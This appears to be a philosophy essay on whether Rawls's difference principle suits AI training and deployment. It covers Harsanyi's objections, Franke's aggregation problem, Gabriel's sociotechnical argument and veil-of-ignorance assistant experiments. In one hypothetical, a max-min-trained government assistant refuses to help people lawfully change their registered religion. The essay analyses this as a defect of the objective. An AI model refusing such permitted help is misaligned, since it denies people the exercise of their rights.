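In §2 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls says he is dealing with a special case, the basic structure of society. The principles that suit it may not work for private associations or smaller groups, and may be irrelevant to everyday customs. He doubts they will be perfectly general, but he expects a suitably modified theory to help with other problems.

Rawls starts with the basic structure partly because people do not choose the institutions they grow up under. These institutions give some people a better start than others, and he says that no appeal to merit or desert could justify such deep inequalities. Members can leave a chess club if they dislike its rules, but nobody can leave the property law and school system that shaped their childhood.

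Rawls gives another reason in *The Basic Structure as Subject* (1978), where he admits that his book had not sufficiently explained the choice of subject. A society that starts out just will eventually stop being just unless its institutions keep correcting the results, even if every transaction looks fair. Suppose a family buys one neighbouring farm in each generation, always at a fair price. After two centuries it may own most of the district, and its tenants' children will start life far behind. No buyer or seller did anything wrong or could have foreseen the outcome, but an inheritance tax can correct it.

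Rawls calls this task maintaining background justice and gives it to institutions. People and associations can then pursue their own aims within the rules, without having to work out how each sale or job offer affects the least advantaged.

### Two patients and one dose

In a 1975 article, Harsanyi attacks both maximin as a rule of choice and the difference principle itself. In his main example, a doctor has two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for one. Patient A is otherwise healthy and would recover fully. Patient B has terminal cancer, and the drug would give him a few more months. Harsanyi says the difference principle requires treating B, the less fortunate patient, while common sense supports treating A.

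In Harsanyi's next example, a society of two people has some resources left over after meeting their material needs, and it cannot divide them. It could teach higher mathematics to one person, who has exceptional talent and a passion for the subject, or train the other, who has a severe learning disability and might learn to tie his shoelaces. He thinks the difference principle requires helping the second person, however small the benefit and however much the first person loses.

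In his 1974 paper, Rawls replied that the maximin criterion is "a macro not a micro principle". He did not intend it to tell a doctor how to treat patients or a university how to treat students. Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense" and responded with larger examples. In one, a country must decide whether to send scarce medical staff to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, a choice that may affect several hundred thousand people. He asked whether Rawls believed that morality changes above some number of people.

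Rawls answered in a note to the 1978 essay that the number of people does not determine which principles apply. For example, a church with a hundred million members is still an association, and a tiny country's tax law is still part of its basic structure. He added that he had never proposed maximin as a basis for morality. In his view, the difference principle is one of several principles, and the others constrain it. He did not find its results implausible in normal cases.

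This deals with the question about numbers, but a national health budget is the responsibility of major institutions. Here Rawls relies on the phrase "normal cases", which excludes the special medical needs and severe disabilities that he sets aside at first. Both of Harsanyi's examples therefore fall outside the first stage of the theory. They also depend on ranking people by health or welfare, which Rawls's index does not do. This reply is consistent, but it does not settle how a health ministry should spend its budget.

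Some philosophers think Rawls's own reasons support applying the principle more widely than he did. Gibson (2021), in *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation*, discusses the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who applies a maximin theory of happiness to individual patients. Tännsjö argues that Rawls wanted to respect the separateness of persons, which means one person's gain cannot make up for another's loss. If so, the principle should hold between any two people, including two patients.

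Gibson replies that the separateness of persons is not enough to establish the difference principle. Rawls also asks on what terms people could willingly cooperate, given that each has a claim to what they can produce only by working together. The principle determines how much of this joint product the better off may keep. Two strangers who need the same drug have not produced it together, so that argument gives neither priority. For health care, Gibson proposes a Rawlsian approach that focuses on fair procedures for allocating treatment instead of a formula for who gets what.

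### Whether a chatbot is a micro case

Training one model on group rewards looks more like the doctor's decision than the legislature's. A single developer knows which groups are involved, estimates what each one wants, and decides how to divide something limited between them. Much as in the shoelaces example, training can give every update to a group whose reward hardly responds, while the other groups gain nothing.

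Rawls's reasons for singling out the basic structure apply weakly to an ordinary chatbot. People can usually stop using it or switch to another, and its style does not determine the class into which anyone is born. The annotators who compare replies need not be cooperating to produce anything. Having very many users would not by itself change this, since Rawls agreed with Harsanyi that numbers are not decisive. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2026) starts from Rawls's restriction of fairness to the basic structure and considers whether algorithms may always be somewhat unfair because of how they work.

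Developers can still use max-min, because Rawls says only that his principles may not suit smaller cases. A developer can raise the lowest group reward because it seems fair to the users, but must justify this with an argument about chatbots, not one about the institutions people are born into.

### When every system raises its own minimum

Ulrik Franke argues in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle* (2024) that even if every algorithm does as much as possible for its own worst-off group, society may not do as much as possible for the least advantaged. According to Franke, many proposals for Rawlsian algorithms rest on the unstated assumption that it will. That assumption would let a defender of the Rawlsian label accept that the difference principle is about society as a whole and still hope to satisfy it one algorithm at a time.

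For example, two systems might each affect the same two groups, with benefits measured on a common scale, such as thousands of dollars a year. System 1 can give each group 3, or it can give 2 to group 1 and 10 to group 2. System 2 can also give each group 3, or it can give 10 to group 1 and 2 to group 2.

| Choice in system 1 | Choice in system 2 | Group 1's total | Group 2's total | Lower total |
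|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | (3, 3) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (2, 10) | (3, 3) | 5 | 13 | 5 |
| (3, 3) | (10, 2) | 13 | 5 | 5 |
| (2, 10) | (10, 2) | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Max-min selects (3, 3) in both systems, because 3 is higher than 2. Each group then gets a total of 6, although both could have had 12. Reaching 12 requires someone to consider both systems together. If only one system changes, the lower total falls from 6 to 5, so even a developer who cares about the overall minimum has no reason to change first.

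The trouble comes from a property of minimums. If system 1 gives the groups a₁ and a₂, and system 2 gives them b₁ and b₂, then:

min(a₁ + b₁, a₂ + b₂) ≥ min(a₁, a₂) + min(b₁, b₂)

Developers who apply max-min to each system separately maximize the right-hand side, but the difference principle concerns the left-hand side. For the unequal pair in the last row of the table, the left-hand side is 12 and the right-hand side is 4. Averages do not have this problem, because the average of the totals always equals the sum of the two systems' averages. As long as the systems do not affect each other, choosing the highest average for each gives the highest average overall.

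The two sides are equal when the same group is lowest in both systems. If one group is lowest under every option in every system, raising the minimum in each also raises the overall minimum. Poor people may well do worst in lending, hiring and housing alike, in which case Franke's point would matter less in practice than the example suggests.

But the group that gets the least from one system can still be well off in society. Suppose that group 1 has 10 from other sources and group 2 has 100. Applying max-min in each system gives totals of 16 and 106. Group 1 would do best if system 1 used (3, 3) and system 2 used (10, 2), which gives 23 and 105. Max-min rules out (10, 2) because group 2 would get only 2 from system 2, even though group 2 has several times as much as group 1 overall.

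*If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), the published response to Franke, suggests that if local use of the principle is not enough, taxing billionaires or paying everyone a basic income may reduce inequality more than adjusting algorithms. It also criticises the limits of Rawlsian political philosophy, although taxes and income support are the kind of institution to which Rawls applies his principle.

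Changing the example shows how strong this suggestion can be. Suppose both systems offer (3, 3) or (2, 10), so group 1 never gets more than group 2. Max-min chooses (3, 3) in each system, which gives each group a total of 6. If both systems choose (2, 10) instead, the totals are 4 and 20, and a tax that moves 8 from group 2 to group 1 leaves each with 12. This assumes that the tax costs nothing to collect and that nobody works less because of it. It also works only for things a government can transfer, such as money, and not for things like respect.

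### Liberties before approval

Even for the basic structure, the difference principle applies only to arrangements that already secure equal liberties and fair opportunity. Max-min training has no such requirements. If a group likes a reply that interferes with someone's liberty, its approval counts like any other. Suppose people use a government-provided assistant to exercise their legal rights, including the right to change their registered religion. Group 1 dislikes seeing the assistant help with this. Most of Group 2 doesn't care, but a few of its members want to convert.

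| | Group 1's reward | Group 2's reward | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps people change their religion | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Refuses to help | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The max-min objective favours refusal. Group 2's reward falls by only one point because it is an average over the whole group, and the people who lose most are a small part of it. Rawls would reject the refusal before comparing anyone's satisfaction.

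Max-min can protect a liberty if the people who need it form a group of their own and their reward falls far enough to make them the worst-off group. The protection depends on how the developers draw the groups and how strongly the members object, and people who have learned not to expect the liberty may object very little.

The example uses a government assistant because a commercial chatbot's refusal to discuss conversion would not normally take away anyone's freedom of religion, since people could ask elsewhere. The closer a model comes to being the only way to exercise a right, the more a refusal resembles a legal restriction.

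Developers could subtract a penalty from the score of any policy that restricts a liberty. In the example, a penalty of 3 would lower the score for refusal from 4 to 1 and reverse the choice. But a large enough gain in approval could outweigh any fixed penalty, and Rawls's order rules out that exchange. To follow that order, developers would have to exclude such policies before comparing rewards. The KL penalty would not exclude them, because it keeps the policy close to the reference model whether or not that model respects liberties.

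Fair opportunity needs separate protection too. An assistant might steer working-class students towards shorter courses and lower-paid jobs in a friendly, encouraging tone. If the students liked its advice, their group reward would be high, and max-min training would not correct the steering.

Harsanyi objected to fixed priorities of this kind, saying that "rigid mechanical rules" cannot do justice to complicated moral problems. Developers would certainly meet such problems. For example, a reply that helps one person find another's home address may serve the first person's freedom but threaten the second's safety. Rawls's order leaves room for judgement because he allows basic liberties to limit one another so that everyone can have the same set. But it rules out giving up a liberty for more income, and by the same reasoning it would rule out giving one up for higher approval.

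### Gabriel's case for including AI

In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, makes the best-developed argument for applying Rawls's principles to AI. He points out that *A Theory of Justice* mentions technology only three times, and argues that we should understand the basic structure as made up of sociotechnical systems, in which people and technology together produce stable ways of doing things. On this view, a court that uses software to assess prisoners is a different institution from a court without it.

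His examples are systems that help to decide who gets bail or parole, who qualifies for welfare or public housing, who can borrow money, and who sees which job advertisements. Gabriel argues that systems like these meet both of the conditions that bring a practice under Rawls's principles:

- **They affect background justice.** A credit or benefits system takes a person's past choices and uses them to decide what that person can do next. Small disadvantages can therefore build up, as they do in an unregulated market. Gabriel quotes the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's observation that labelling someone a bad risk and charging them more for a loan makes them more likely to default.
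- **They have profound effects on people's lives.** A decision about food support, housing or parole can change a person's prospects and bring them up against the state's power to coerce.

Gabriel then applies all of Rawls's principles. Equal liberties rule out public systems that apply rules unevenly because of bias. Rawls allowed the list of liberties to depend partly on a society's technology, so Gabriel suggests that it may now need to include privacy. Fair opportunity may require systems that counteract existing disadvantages, since treating everyone alike can leave those disadvantages in place. Gabriel admits that this could conflict with treating individuals consistently. Citizens are also entitled to an explanation of the systems that shape their lives, which is hard to reconcile with secret hiring or lending algorithms.

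According to Gabriel, the difference principle requires a system to make the worst off as well off as any alternative design could, not just better off than they are now. He also rejects the idea that companies may build whatever they like if governments redistribute the proceeds afterwards, because some inequalities are easier to prevent than to repair, especially those that affect people's self-respect. This partly answers the published response to Franke, since taxation alone is not enough.

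At one point Gabriel asks whether a system does the most it can for "the least advantaged member of that system". Taken literally, this would bring back Franke's problem, since the person who does worst in one system may have many advantages outside it. Elsewhere in the essay he refers to the worst-off members of society, which avoids the problem. Rawls treats the major institutions "as one scheme", so a parole or benefits system could belong to the basic structure without having to satisfy the difference principle by itself. A government would ask what the system, alongside taxes, schools and courts, contributes to the position of the least advantaged.

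Gabriel is less confident that the principles apply to AI outside major institutions. He thinks search and recommendation systems probably affect people profoundly, because they influence what people believe and want. He is less sure whether these systems are needed to maintain background justice, and he calls attempts to extend the principles this far "somewhat inconclusive". He adds that justice can restrict activities outside the basic structure. For example, Rawls did not count the media as part of that structure, but still required them to operate in a way that protects fair political participation.

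Westerstrand (2025), in *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems*, builds on Gabriel and argues that some technology companies themselves now belong to the basic structure. She cites the effects of their systems, the power of the companies and the inability of regulation alone to deal with them. She also sets out two opposing views. Abraham Singer holds that corporations should remain outside the basic structure, because Rawls wanted to protect freedom of association, and that governments should regulate them from above. Brian Berkey thinks a company has duties of justice if its conduct affects people's ability to live as free and equal citizens, whether or not it belongs to the basic structure. Westerstrand objects that Berkey's view stretches Rawls's theory too far.

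These views lead to different conclusions about the same model. A developer might license one language model to a benefits office and also sell it as a writing assistant. If legal coercion is the test, the difference principle covers only the first use. If profound effects are the test, it might also cover the second, but only if people's prospects came to depend heavily on the writing assistant. Both tests depend on how people use the model, which a developer may not know when training it. Gabriel's argument therefore supports applying Rawls's principles to some deployments of a model more clearly than it supports building one of those principles into the model's general training.

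### An assistant behind the veil of ignorance

Gabriel also worked with Laura Weidinger, Kevin McKee and colleagues on the tree-harvesting experiments described earlier, in which people who did not know their own position were more likely to have an AI assistant put the worst-off player first. The researchers recorded their plans in advance for two of the five studies.

Each participant played with three computer-controlled players, and all four gathered wood from separate fields. The assistant could either work mostly in the dense fields, where it gathered the most wood, or help the players with sparse fields.

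Participants' political views did not adequately explain the effect of the veil. The researchers then told participants how the assistant would affect them and let them choose again. Those who had first chosen without knowing their position were more likely to keep their choice, even when changing it would have benefited them. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil of ignorance may be a suitable way to choose principles for AI.

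This result is good evidence that people can find it fair for an AI system to put the worst off first. One assistant serving four players is about as small a case as Harsanyi's example of the doctor, so the result also counts against his suggestion that common sense rejects such priority on a small scale. But the players were competing for wood, while in Harsanyi's example one patient would have to give up a full recovery so that another could live a few months longer.

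The results give less support to max-min over group rewards. The assistant identified the worst-off players by their fields, which are closer to Rawls's primary goods than to preferences. Under a max-min objective, it would have helped whichever player was least satisfied, who might have been a demanding player in a dense field. The participants were also choosing a rule for one assistant and had no say over who owned the fields, whereas Rawls's parties choose principles for the institutions that determine who owns what.

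### What the principle would assess

A government applying the difference principle to AI would compare whole sets of institutions by what the least advantaged could expect under each. Each set would cover who can own and sell AI systems, how the tax system shares the profits, what happens to workers whose jobs disappear, and which public decisions a model may make. The model's behaviour would be one part of each set.

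Suppose a national employment service can use either of two models to match people with jobs. Model K finds unskilled workers slightly better jobs than model J, but its replies are blunter and people like them less. The government could also add a wage supplement, paid for by higher taxes on professionals. All the options protect liberties and fair opportunity equally well.

| Option | Lowest group reward | Unskilled workers' yearly income | Professionals' yearly income |
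|---|---|---|---|
| Model J, present taxes | 0.6 | $21,000 | $80,000 |
| Model K, present taxes | 0.4 | $22,000 | $84,000 |
| Model J with wage supplement | 0.6 | $24,000 | $75,000 |
| Model K with wage supplement | 0.4 | $25,000 | $79,000 |

Max-min over group rewards selects model J and ranks it the same with or without the tax. If income stands in for the whole index of primary goods, the difference principle selects model K with the supplement. Changing the model raises unskilled workers' income by $1,000, while the supplement raises it by $3,000. A developer who controls only the model could achieve at most the $1,000 gain.

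A full assessment would have to consider more than income. If model K's bluntness made unemployed people feel that the state held them in contempt, it would damage the social bases of their self-respect, which are also primary goods. A low reward from this group might be a useful warning of that damage, but evaluators would still have to find out whether people merely disliked the style or had good reason to feel humiliated.

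The evidence would also arrive too slowly for a training algorithm, which needs a score within seconds of each reply. An employment service's effect on people's earnings may take years to appear, and it depends on the economy and on other institutions. A government could introduce the models in different regions and compare how the incomes and job prospects of the least advantaged changed. Developers could meanwhile train on something quicker to measure, such as whether people found suitable work within three months, and change that target if later figures showed it was misleading.
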